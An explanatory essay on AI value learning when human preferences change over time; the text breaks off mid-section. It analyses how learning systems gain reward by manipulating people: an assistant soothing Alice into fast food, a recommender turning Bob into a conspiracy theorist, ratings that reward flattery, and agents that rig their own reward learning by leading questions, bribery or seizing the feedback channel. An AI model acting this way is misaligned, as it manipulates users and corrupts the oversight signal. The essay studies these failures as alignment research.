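# Learning values from human preferences when the preferences can be changed

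## What value learning is and why changeable preferences are a problem for it

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want) in which a system infers what people want from their choices, statements or ratings and then acts on the result. If such a system is told to do whatever people want, and someone could change people so that they no longer minded dying, the system could satisfy its instruction either by keeping people alive or by changing them and letting them die. Nobody would deliberately specify the second option, but value learning allows it because the system takes its goal from people's preferences, which can change.

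Designers turned to learning because goals written by hand tend to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and earns the most reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. The fault lies in the reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, which the system tries to maximise. A value learner instead infers its reward function from evidence about people. Most of that evidence is behaviour (de Font-Reaulx, 2025, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*), and people care about far more than their actions can show, so the learner has to extrapolate from a small sample.

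### Three ways to learn what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) posed it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is the problem of extracting an agent's reward function from its observed, optimal behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates it with an expert's routes through a city. The learner might describe each route by its time, tolls and scenery, then search for the weights on those features that best explain the routes the expert took. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stresses, so the learner needs further assumptions to pick one.

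Drivers make mistakes, so the learner commonly assumes that a driver is more likely to take better routes but won't always take the best one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule, called Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). When β is zero, the driver chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always taking the best route.

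Suppose she takes the motorway on all fifty trips in spring, changes her mind about what a drive is for, and takes the coast road on all fifty trips in autumn. The learner has to fit a single reward function to all hundred trips. Under the Boltzmann rule, an even split means equal rewards, so the learner concludes that she is indifferent between the two roads, when in fact she preferred the motorway in spring and the coast road in autumn.

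Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two other faults in this method as a way to achieve alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could wrongly adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Second, the robot learns less from a person who makes coffee efficiently than from one who stops to show it where the spare supplies are. Their alternative, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ, which the human knows and the robot does not, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot earns more reward by learning.

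In their example, the players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items; the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two paperclips. If the robot started with every θ equally likely and assumes she made the item she values more, its average estimate of θ will be 0.75 and it will make 90 paperclips. The example doesn't consider what happens if the human's preference changes from θ = 0.8 to θ = 0.2 between the two moves. The 90 paperclips would then be worth 18 to her instead of 72, while 90 staples would be worth 72. The model can't represent this change, because its definition calls the reward parameters "static" and the game draws θ once, before anybody moves.

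Training on human ratings requires less of people, who only have to recognise good behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. As the comparisons came in, they repeatedly refitted a reward model to all those collected so far, while the agent learned to increase the reward that the model predicted. The formula linking ratings to reward is much like the Boltzmann rule. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two clips, the probability that the rater prefers A is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and developers later used similar methods to make language models follow instructions.

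A rater might compare blunt and gentle answers from a chatbot, picking the blunt one 300 times in January and, after a hard spring, the gentle one 100 times in June. The January choices stay in the database and outnumber the June ones, so the fitted model still favours bluntness. Christiano and colleagues allow for inconsistent raters by assuming a 10% chance that any choice is random, but this only treats the June choices as errors. They also warn that the reward function may be "non-stationary" during training, but by this they mean the learner's estimate of it, not the rater's preferences.

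In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend this criticism to existing alignment techniques in general, which represent what a person wants with a single static reward function. This does no harm for many tasks. The experiments with real raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the raters' views of backflips probably changed little in that time. Carroll and colleagues ask what would happen if the same learning method were applied to the same person twice, 80 years apart. An assistant that someone uses for decades faces a problem closer to that one.

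The natural way to fix outdated ratings is to keep learning, for example by discarding old ratings and asking people again every month. This works, but the system then pursues whatever people come to want, including whatever it has led them to want.

### Better estimates, better beliefs and new preferences

Whether a learner should follow a change depends on what has changed, which the data often don't show. A woman might leave her umbrella at home every day for two weeks and then take it one wet morning. *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, an essay on decisions that alter what one values, uses the example of an umbrella to show that the choice to take one depends on both how likely rain seems and how much one values staying dry.

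The two weeks may have been dry, and an observer may have wrongly guessed that she didn't mind rain. In that case, the observer learns on the wet morning that the guess was wrong, but the woman hasn't changed. Or it may have rained on and off and caught her unprepared until she started reading the forecast. Her beliefs have then improved, but she disliked getting wet all along. Or she may have known about the rain and used to enjoy walking in it but no longer does. Only in this last case has her preference changed. From here on, preference modification means any change in what a person wants that is not just a better estimate of what they already wanted.

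People also estimate their own preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film viewer who tries a range of genres before settling on thrillers. In their model, the viewer has a true reward function, R*, and gets better at acting on it, while a predictor tries to infer R* from the viewer's choices alone. How well the predictor can do this depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose the predictor knows only that the viewer has "no regret", meaning that the average shortfall against the best possible behaviour shrinks towards zero. The predictor can then identify the best choice, but no method can guarantee a good reconstruction of the rewards, because in the worst case the total error grows in proportion to time. If the viewer instead follows the Boltzmann rule, using an estimate that converges to R* fast enough, a predictor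 that counts how often the viewer picks each option does have a guarantee for the rewards themselves.

This improves on methods that treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. But R* doesn't change over time, so if the viewer's taste really moved from thrillers to documentaries, the model would have to treat the viewer as discovering a love of documentaries that was there from the start. With acquired tastes, it isn't even obvious that there is a fact about whether someone discovered a taste or developed a new one. Someone who comes to love opera after ten tedious evenings may have done either, and her ticket purchases would be the same in both cases.

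Existing value-learning methods mostly don't separate preferences from beliefs, emotions and passing urges. Carroll and colleagues point out that a method that assumes near-rational choice may conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that a person who swore off doughnuts and then ate one prefers to eat doughnuts. They therefore tie a reward function to a person's "cognitive state", which is made up of preferences, beliefs, emotions and passing urges. They would rather not count a change of belief, or a loss of interest in breakfast after eating it, as a change of reward. But excluding such changes requires separating them from changes in preferences, and they doubt that anyone can do this fully.

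More of the same data may not help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that people act to frustrate their own preferences. So a learner needs assumptions to tell different kinds of change apart, and wrong assumptions can do harm. For example, a system that treats every new preference as a better estimate will conclude that people who were successfully manipulated wanted what they now prefer all along.

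### Where changes in preference come from

Preferences sometimes drift without anyone steering them, as when people age, have children, emigrate, or tire of music they used to play every day. An AI system would have to cope with this drift even if it had no influence on anyone.

Persuasion is different because someone intends to change another person's mind. Carroll and colleagues list advertising, political campaigns, therapy, education and government "nudging" among the established ways of influencing people. An AI system can take part in any of these, either because its operator asks it to or because its objective rewards influencing people.

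Preferences can also change as a side effect of what a system does. A navigation app might leave drivers less interested in exploring, though its designers only meant to save them time. Training can turn such a side effect into a strategy. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health scores higher than constantly encouraging good habits. So the assistant supports her eating fast food, and Alice ends up satisfied and approves of what happened. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the objective contains an influence incentive, which means that changing people's preferences is a way to score higher.

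Drugs, genetic engineering and brain technology can also change preferences by altering the mind directly. Appetite-suppressing drugs already change how much people want to eat, and finer control over the brain might change their ambitions, attachments or fear of death. Listeners can judge an argument and reject it, but a drug may work even on people who would have rejected every argument for its effects. If genetic engineering changes someone's preferences before birth, the system has no earlier preferences to consult.

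The source of a change in someone's preferences is not enough to judge whether the change is welcome. Antidepressants act directly on the brain, and many patients are glad of how the drugs change what they want, while gradual change in everyday life can make a person bitter. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that value change can be legitimate or illegitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how people's values change.

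### What robustness would mean

A value-learning procedure is robust to changeable preferences if it gives acceptable results whichever of these changes occurs and gains nothing by causing them.

A system that learns ordinary facts usually gains nothing by changing them. One that measures mountains, for example, scores no better when a mountain is taller. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) explains that learning values is different because the agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and its existing values affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process. Suppose a system's score is the satisfaction that people report at the end of the year. Curing their insomnia would bring them to 7 out of 10, while a drug that stops them minding the insomnia would bring them to 9 and cost less. The drug would therefore earn the system a higher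 score, even if the system measured everyone's satisfaction perfectly.

A designer could remove that gain by having the system read people's preferences only once. The system could not then get a better target by influencing people, though it might still change them while pursuing the target it had. When a woman was fifty, it would also still be acting on what she wanted at twenty. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* sets a broader requirement, that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. Some proposals, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, use what people would want on reflection rather than what they want now, but the reflection still has to start from somebody's preferences at some time.

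Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "acceptable", because people may judge the same result differently after their preferences change. If a treatment has left people with no objection to dying, a system that accurately learns and follows their present preferences may let them die, while one that does the same with their earlier preferences will try to save them.

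## Which preferences count: those before, during or after a change

A system that serves someone whose preferences change has to judge its actions by the earlier preferences, the later ones or some mixture. Designers often make this choice without noticing, because it follows from when they collect people's ratings for training. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model that makes the choice explicit and used it to compare eight possible rules. All eight have faults. Some reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want, and others leave it able to do very little.

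### A model with more than one reward function

The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard way to describe a task for a learning system. At each step in an MDP, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon. An MDP has a single reward function, which stays the same throughout.

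The Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- Θ, the cognitive states that the person can be in, each written θ.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for that step as a person in cognitive state θ would judge it. There is one such function for each θ.

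The transition function T lets a single action change both the world and the person. Each reward function also scores every step, including steps taken while the person is in some other cognitive state. So the model can represent a woman who today objects to gambling adverts she would enjoy next year.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the whole horizon. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. If there is such a policy, the system can follow it; otherwise, somebody has to decide which reward functions to use.

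Treating θ as part of the state lets a single reward function cover everything, but the designer still has to decide which θ scores each step. Using the current θ amounts to adopting the real-time rule without arguing for it. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary MDP can express the designer's chosen rule for scoring whole histories, provided that its state records everything that has happened so far. The mathematics of optimisation can therefore handle changing preferences, but it gives no reason to prefer one rule to another. The designer faces this choice even though the model assumes that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change, which no real system does.

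### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Each showing is worth −100 under his original preferences and 100 under his changed ones. Doing nothing is worth 10 under his original preferences and −100 under his changed ones, based on another example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

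The system has eight possible plans over three steps. The table gives their totals when Bob starts with his original preferences. The real-time column scores each step by the preferences Bob has when the step begins, while the other two columns each use a single set of preferences throughout.

| Plan | Real-time total | By original preferences | By changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, nothing, nothing | 30 | 30 | −300 |
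| Nothing, nothing, show | −80 | −80 | −100 |
| Nothing, show, nothing | −190 | −80 | −100 |
| Show, nothing, nothing | −190 | −80 | −100 |
| Nothing, show, show | 10 | −190 | 100 |
| Show, nothing, show | −300 | −190 | 100 |
| Show, show, nothing | −100 | −190 | 100 |
| Show, show, show | 100 | −300 | 300 |

The best plan by Bob's original preferences is never to show him anything, while the best plan by his changed preferences is to show him conspiracy theories every time. No plan is best by both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

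Under the real-time rule, the best plan is to show Bob conspiracy theories at every step, which scores 100 over three steps, against 30 for leaving him alone. The first showing scores −100 because Bob objects to it, but it changes him into someone who approves, so each later showing scores 100. His original objection therefore counts only once, however long the plan runs. Over H steps, constant showing scores 100H − 200 and leaving him alone scores 10H. Leaving him alone is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but constant showing scores higher over three or more.

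The real-time rule's total would mean that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if 100 points from the changed Bob can make up for −100 from the original Bob, and nothing in the model puts their scores on a common scale. If the changed Bob's scores were half as large, constant showing would total 0 over three steps and the recommendation would flip. Bob also can't protect himself by exaggerating his objection. If the original Bob could lower his score for a showing to −1,000 to block it, the changed Bob could raise his own to offset it, and both could keep exaggerating without limit.

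The real-time rule can also override a preference that never changes. Carroll and colleagues describe a person who scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before a change, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 after it. Three steps of inaction total 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing the person twice and then doing nothing totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the real-time rule recommends influence. Yet the scores are meant to be the person's own evaluations of what the system does, and they favour inaction both before and after the change. One could argue for the rule's recommendation if the scores measured happiness instead.

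### Lock-in, and a poet who hates poetry

Under the initial-preference rule, the system leaves the original Bob alone, because by his original preferences inaction scores 30 and constantly showing him conspiracy theories scores −300. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the same rule uses the last column of the table and recommends showing him conspiracy theories at every step. This creates lock-in, because the system would continue even if Bob somehow returned to his original outlook and asked it to stop. The rule counts only the preferences he had when the system started.

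Retraining the system from time to time wouldn't necessarily free Bob from his conspiracy theories, because he would still believe them each time the system checked his preferences and would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot could keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

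The initial-preference rule can give a system a reason to change someone, even though it ignores later preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their example, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he is doing nothing about it. An AI assistant could motivate him. Once he was a poet, though, he would dislike the life and score each further step of it at −10.

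If Derek's initial preferences are the ones that count, the assistant should get him writing and then encourage him to continue forever. The assistant doesn't aim to change what he wants, but living the life he asked for changes it. Replacing the −10 with a lower number, however low, wouldn't change the recommendation. Under the real-time rule, which did so badly with Bob, the assistant would leave Derek alone.

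Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula picks the right preferences in every case, using the example that supplied Bob's do-nothing rewards. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores a nudge at −100 while tired and at 100 once she has energy. Bob's numbers are the same, but many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana. Any rule that takes only the states, actions and rewards as input must treat the two alike.

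The model probably leaves out something that distinguishes Bob from Diana, such as whether the system deceived anyone. To include it, the designer would have to know which facts matter and collect them from people. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for a system that can influence its users in many different ways.

### Eight rules compared

The table lists the eight rules under the names Carroll and colleagues give them. Real-time Reward is the real-time rule, and Initial Reward is the initial-preference rule. Bob and Derek both start with their original preferences, and Bob's horizon is three steps.

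| Rule | Preferences that score each step | With Bob, the system | With Derek, the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time Reward | Those the person has at that step | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final Reward | Those the person has at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial Reward | Those the person has at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
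| Natural Shifts Reward | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained RT Reward | Those at that step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic Reward | Those at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged Reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
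| ParetoUD | Every set the person could have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final Reward has a sensible motive, since people are often better at judging an experience once it is over. But the system can change the preferences used to score its actions. Even with a single step, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100, because it is scored by the preferences it gave him, while doing nothing scores only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters or misleads the rater can therefore earn a higher score. The comparison is a simplification, because it treats a rater's opinion of one answer as a preference that the answer can change.

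Natural Shifts Reward avoids locking people into their starting preferences, because its standard is the preferences they would have had at each point without the system. However, it can't credit a system for helping someone develop better preferences than those. It also gives the wrong result for Derek, who without the system would have kept his ambition. Constrained RT Reward goes further and forbids the system from altering how preferences develop, for better or worse. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves doing nothing as the only permitted policy. The ban would also be strange for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose job is partly to change people.

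Applying either rule requires knowing what would have happened without the system. In the examples, doing nothing is one of the actions. In practice, researchers studying the influence of social media feeds have compared them with chronological feeds, random recommendations and having no platform at all. The same feed might count as influencing someone when compared with one of these baselines but not with another.

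Privileged Reward works well if the designer picks the right preferences, but picking them is the original problem. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a form of Privileged Reward, along with methods that try to correct people's choices for bias. The rule can also repeat the trouble with Derek, because if the designer decides that his ambition is what counts, the system will push him into a life he dislikes.

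ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. A policy passes this test if, for every θ the person could reach, its expected total is at least as high as that of doing nothing. The system then chooses a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by some θ and at least as good by all the rest.

In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but they would agree with present-day Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In Bob's case, each showing lowers the three-step total by 110 under his original preferences, so every plan that includes a showing fails the test. The test also rules out a nudge from Diana's trainer, because Diana would object when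 tired.

ParetoUD resembles a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for government nudges. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had argued that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew replied that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgement, so his test requires the person's agreement both before and after the nudge.

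ParetoUD is stricter, because it also counts the preferences of possible selves that the person will never become. If a system could turn a user into someone who hates all assistance, that possible self could block help that the actual user wants before and after receiving it. This makes the rule hard to exploit, but in many settings it rules out every useful action. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation, and suggest that where no action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

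Klassen and colleagues have tried to move away from scoring by one set of preferences or another. They measure how satisfied people are over a whole course of events instead of after each output, according to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026). This helps when what matters depends on history, such as whether the system kept an earlier promise. But the eight rules already score whole histories, and they differ in whose satisfaction they measure.

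Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that designers should regulate how a system affects the development of preferences, so that people's values stay coherent, grounded in good evidence, protected against manipulation and endorsed on reflection. These criteria use the kind of information that could distinguish Bob from Diana. But somebody has to define manipulation and good evidence, so the normative choice is now made in those definitions.

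### How far ahead the system plans

Designers also control the horizon, which is how far ahead a system optimizes. Some earlier researchers wanted to keep it short so that systems would have no incentive to change people for later gain, while others found that a longer horizon can remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues show that both can be right, because the horizon affects influence in several ways.

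A long horizon lets a system discover slow kinds of influence. If it takes twenty conversations to win someone over, a system trained on episodes of ten conversations can't discover that doing so works. More time also increases the reward from influence, as it did with Bob. A theorem in the paper covers the real-time rule in cases with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy will bring about the change once the horizon is long enough.

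The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Bob, because he can return to his original outlook, but the same arithmetic works. Suppose that as a conspiracy theorist he scored each showing at 11 instead of 100, just above the 10 he originally gets from being left alone. Constant showing would still score higher from step 112 onwards, with a total of 1,121 against 1,120. So a small gain per step is enough to favor influence if the system plans over years, and a stronger initial objection would only delay the point at which influence scores higher.

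Short horizons have the opposite problem, because they miss harms that come later. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait raises a user's enjoyment for one step and then leaves them disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that looks one step ahead will choose the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will mostly avoid it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. But Carroll and colleagues suggest that a longer horizon could also let a recommender find ways to make people addicted. They say it is still unclear whether real recommenders do this.

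As the horizon lengthens, influence can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile. In one of the paper's constructed cases, influence takes two steps that cost 10 each, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction earns 1 per step. Influence is the better choice for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, and inaction is better for any shorter or longer horizon.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might pick one video at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. That prediction depends on what the user and the recommender will do next. If the company keeps retraining the predictor on the latest data, and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will approach the same policy as a system that planned the whole session. Real recommenders have shifting audiences and extra filters, so the argument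 shows only that choosing one video at a time doesn't guarantee short-sightedness.

### The same question without AI

People faced this problem in their own lives before recommender systems existed. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices that change what the chooser values, such as becoming a parent, "big decisions". Parfit considered whether a person could step outside time and assess their life as a whole. He rejected this as a practical possibility because people make every assessment at a particular moment in their lives, as they also do when they rate an AI system.

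Pettigrew came to the question while deciding whether to adopt a child. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he explains that someone could prefer to remain childless now but expect that, as a parent, they would value raising the child above almost everything else. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, in which the present self decides for the group until the next self takes over. The present self owes something to future selves because they will live with its decisions, and it may owe something to past selves if they made sacrifices for it. It may give its own values somewhat more weight, but Pettigrew doesn't say exactly how much weight each self should get.

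In Bob's case, the best choice depends on how much weight his preferences at each step receive. If the system always shows him conspiracy theories, the original Bob values the whole three-step plan at −300, and the Bob of the two later steps values it at 300. Weighting the three steps equally gives an average of 100, which is higher than the 30 from leaving him alone. If the original Bob gets half the weight, the average falls to 0, and leaving him alone is better. The two options are equal when the original Bob's weight is 45%, and Pettigrew's account provides no rule for choosing a weight above or below that.

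Carroll and colleagues raise two further doubts. If a person resets the weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent. It also isn't clear that weights and values are separate, since Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about the happiness of a future conspiracy theorist.

Adoption is the strongest case for counting later preferences, because a parent knows what raising a child is like, while someone who has never done it is partly guessing. People who judge only by their present values would also turn down many changes that they would later be glad of. But the argument depends on the later self having learned something. Bob's approval of his change comes from the conspiracy theories themselves, and nothing in the model indicates that he learned anything from them.

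The best argument for counting the preferences people have at the time is that they have to live through each moment. Derek the poet gets up every morning to a life he dislikes, and it seems harsh to tell him that his younger self's ambition justifies it. An AI assistant that follows people's present preferences also lets them change their minds without having to justify the change by their old preferences. But the system exploits this deference to present preferences when it changes Bob in order to please him.

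The clear advantage of earlier preferences is that a system can't have produced what a person wanted before using it. Following earlier preferences also lets people make commitments, as when Alice, in the earlier example, asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. But it can be hard to say what the earlier preferences were. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the odds are identical. If a system has to follow someone's first answer, it may be following a preference that came from the wording of the question.

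Families and doctors face the conflict between earlier and present values when someone has dementia. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) describes Mr Amato, who lives fairly contentedly in a care home. He walks around its common areas half undressed and has almost no privacy. He doesn't seem to mind, but he used to think that propriety and privacy were part of living with dignity. In another case, Ms Bell is happily giving away heirlooms that she once cared about keeping in the family.

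The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser holds that a person's interests depend on what they can still care about. She calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely reduced mental abilities. Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, distinguished people's interest in pleasant experiences from their "critical interests", which concern whether their lives are going well by standards they believe in. Once a person has lost any sense of their life as a whole, Dworkin would go by the standards they used to hold.

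The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts that former values can matter but thinks Dworkin turns to them too soon. She first argued that people keep authority over their own good for as long as they can value things, even if they can't assess their whole life. She later required only that they be able to care about something in a sustained way. Ms Bell clearly cares about making her neighbours happy, so on Jaworska's view her present outlook is decisive and she can give the heirlooms away.

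Franklin-Hall objects that Dworkin and Jaworska don't explain why former values should count for nothing until a person crosses some threshold and then take over completely. He would decide value by value. If Mr Amato can still understand what privacy meant to him and why, his indifference is a change of mind and others should respect it. If he can no longer understand it, he hasn't revised the value, so his old view stands as his last real verdict on privacy, even though his present likes and dislikes still count on other matters. Franklin-Hall considers only what is good for the person, setting aside other people's interests and the person's right to run their own life, so his argument doesn't settle what the care home should do.

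His test could also be useful outside dementia, because it doesn't favour the preferences held at any particular time. Under this test, Bob's approval, however sincere, should count as a change of mind only if he can still see what he used to have against conspiracy theories. But Bob could pass even after a skilful persuader had worked on him, if he were left able to recite all his old reasons and sure that he had outgrown them.

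## How a learning system can steer what it learns

The eight rules in the previous section assumed that the system knew what a person would want in every state of mind. A real system has to find this out, usually while acting on what it has already learned, so its actions can affect what it finds.

A common reason for not worrying about this is that agents tend to protect their goals. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it, because he doesn't want anyone to die and can see what he would do after taking it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to protect its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it.

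*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this argument and finds that it needs two conditions. The agent must predict how changing itself would change its later behaviour, and it must evaluate that future by its current goal. In one example, a chess program is rewarded for winning, but a bug in the text interface lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that always gives the maximum reward. Typing the command is the program's best move if it evaluates the future by the goal it will have then, but a bad move if it uses its current goal, because it would stop trying to win.

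A system told to pursue whatever people want can meet both conditions and still change what people want. For example, a waiter told to bring diners whatever they order could follow that instruction while talking every table into having the soup, because the soup is ready. Gandhi's refusal doesn't rule this out, because the system would be giving the pill to the people whose wishes it follows, and its own goal would stay the same.

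### Avoiding the question

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the problem using an agent that is unsure whether it should bake people a cake or kill them. It gives each goal a 50% chance of being correct. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which goal is correct before it acts. Each cake scores 1 under the cake goal, and each death scores 1 under the death goal.

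Suppose first that the agent judges its future actions by its present values, as Everitt and colleagues recommend for ordinary agents. If it asks, half the time it will hear "cake" and bake one, which is worth 0.5 under its evenly divided values. The other half of the time it will hear "death" and cause three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. So judging by present values, which protects an ordinary agent's goals, keeps this agent from asking and therefore from learning.

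A designer could instead have the agent judge its future actions by the values it will have by then. Asking would then be worth 1 in the cake case and 3 in the death case, or 2 on average, so the agent would ask. But suppose it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking is then worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly divided until somebody answers. So it avoids the question and causes three deaths. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to hear an answer it already knows.

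An agent that learns by asking questions could steer what it learns in many ordinary ways. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, ask people when they are tired, or use leading questions and ambiguous wording. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

To rule this out, he proposes a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". It copies the rule that someone who expects evidence to make them more confident of something tomorrow should already be more confident of it today. Likewise, no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give a candidate goal. An answer can move the cake goal from 50% to 0% or 100%, but the agent must expect the average to stay at 50%.

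### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a more general version of the problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. They call the full record of a system's actions and observations a history, h. A learning process, ρ, takes each complete history and returns a probability distribution over reward functions, written P(R | h, ρ). This definition covers learning by questioning or watching people, but also a system that writes its own goal on a piece of paper and reads it back.

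The system looks for the policy π with the highest value

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

The formula scores each history using the reward functions that the system would have learned by the end of it. The inner sum gives one number for each history, so it is a single, fixed reward function. A learner of this kind would refuse Gandhi's pill, but steering what it learns may still be the best way to score highly on its fixed goal.

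*Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the paper, illustrates steering with a coin toss whose result the system hasn't seen. Heads means that one reward function is correct, and tails means that another is. If the system looks, its probability for heads will become 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the expected probability is still one half, the same as if it doesn't look. If the system turns the coin to heads, the expected probability rises to 1. A learning process is riggable if the system's choice of actions can change the expected reward function in this way, and unriggable if it can't at any point in any history.

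A small new ability can make a process riggable. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot earns reward for admitting forum users who know a password. At first, it can only send users a fixed message asking for the password, so it can't affect who knows it. If the designer then lets the bot send any message, its best plan is to tell everyone the password and let them in. A reader of the post objects that knowing a password is just a poor measure of who has permission. A better measure would fix the forum, but it wouldn't be enough for value learning, where the system may be able to change what it is measuring.

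Uninfluenceable learning is a stronger requirement. Each possible environment μ must settle the probability of every reward function, whatever the system does, and the history may serve only as evidence about which environment the system is in:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Armstrong and colleagues compare the two requirements using a child who asks either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. This procedure can be any of three kinds, depending on what the child believes beforehand.

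| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

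With the last belief, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. The middle case is less obvious. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, the banker's reward function becomes certain, so this environment would have to make it the correct one. If the child asks the father, the doctor's reward function would have to be correct for the same reason. The environment can't make both correct, so the answer depends partly on which parent the child asks.

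### Asking the guards

*Learning and manipulating learning* returns to cake and death with the two guards of the familiar riddle, one of whom always lies while the other always tells the truth. An AI system wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and the post considers three ways to find out:

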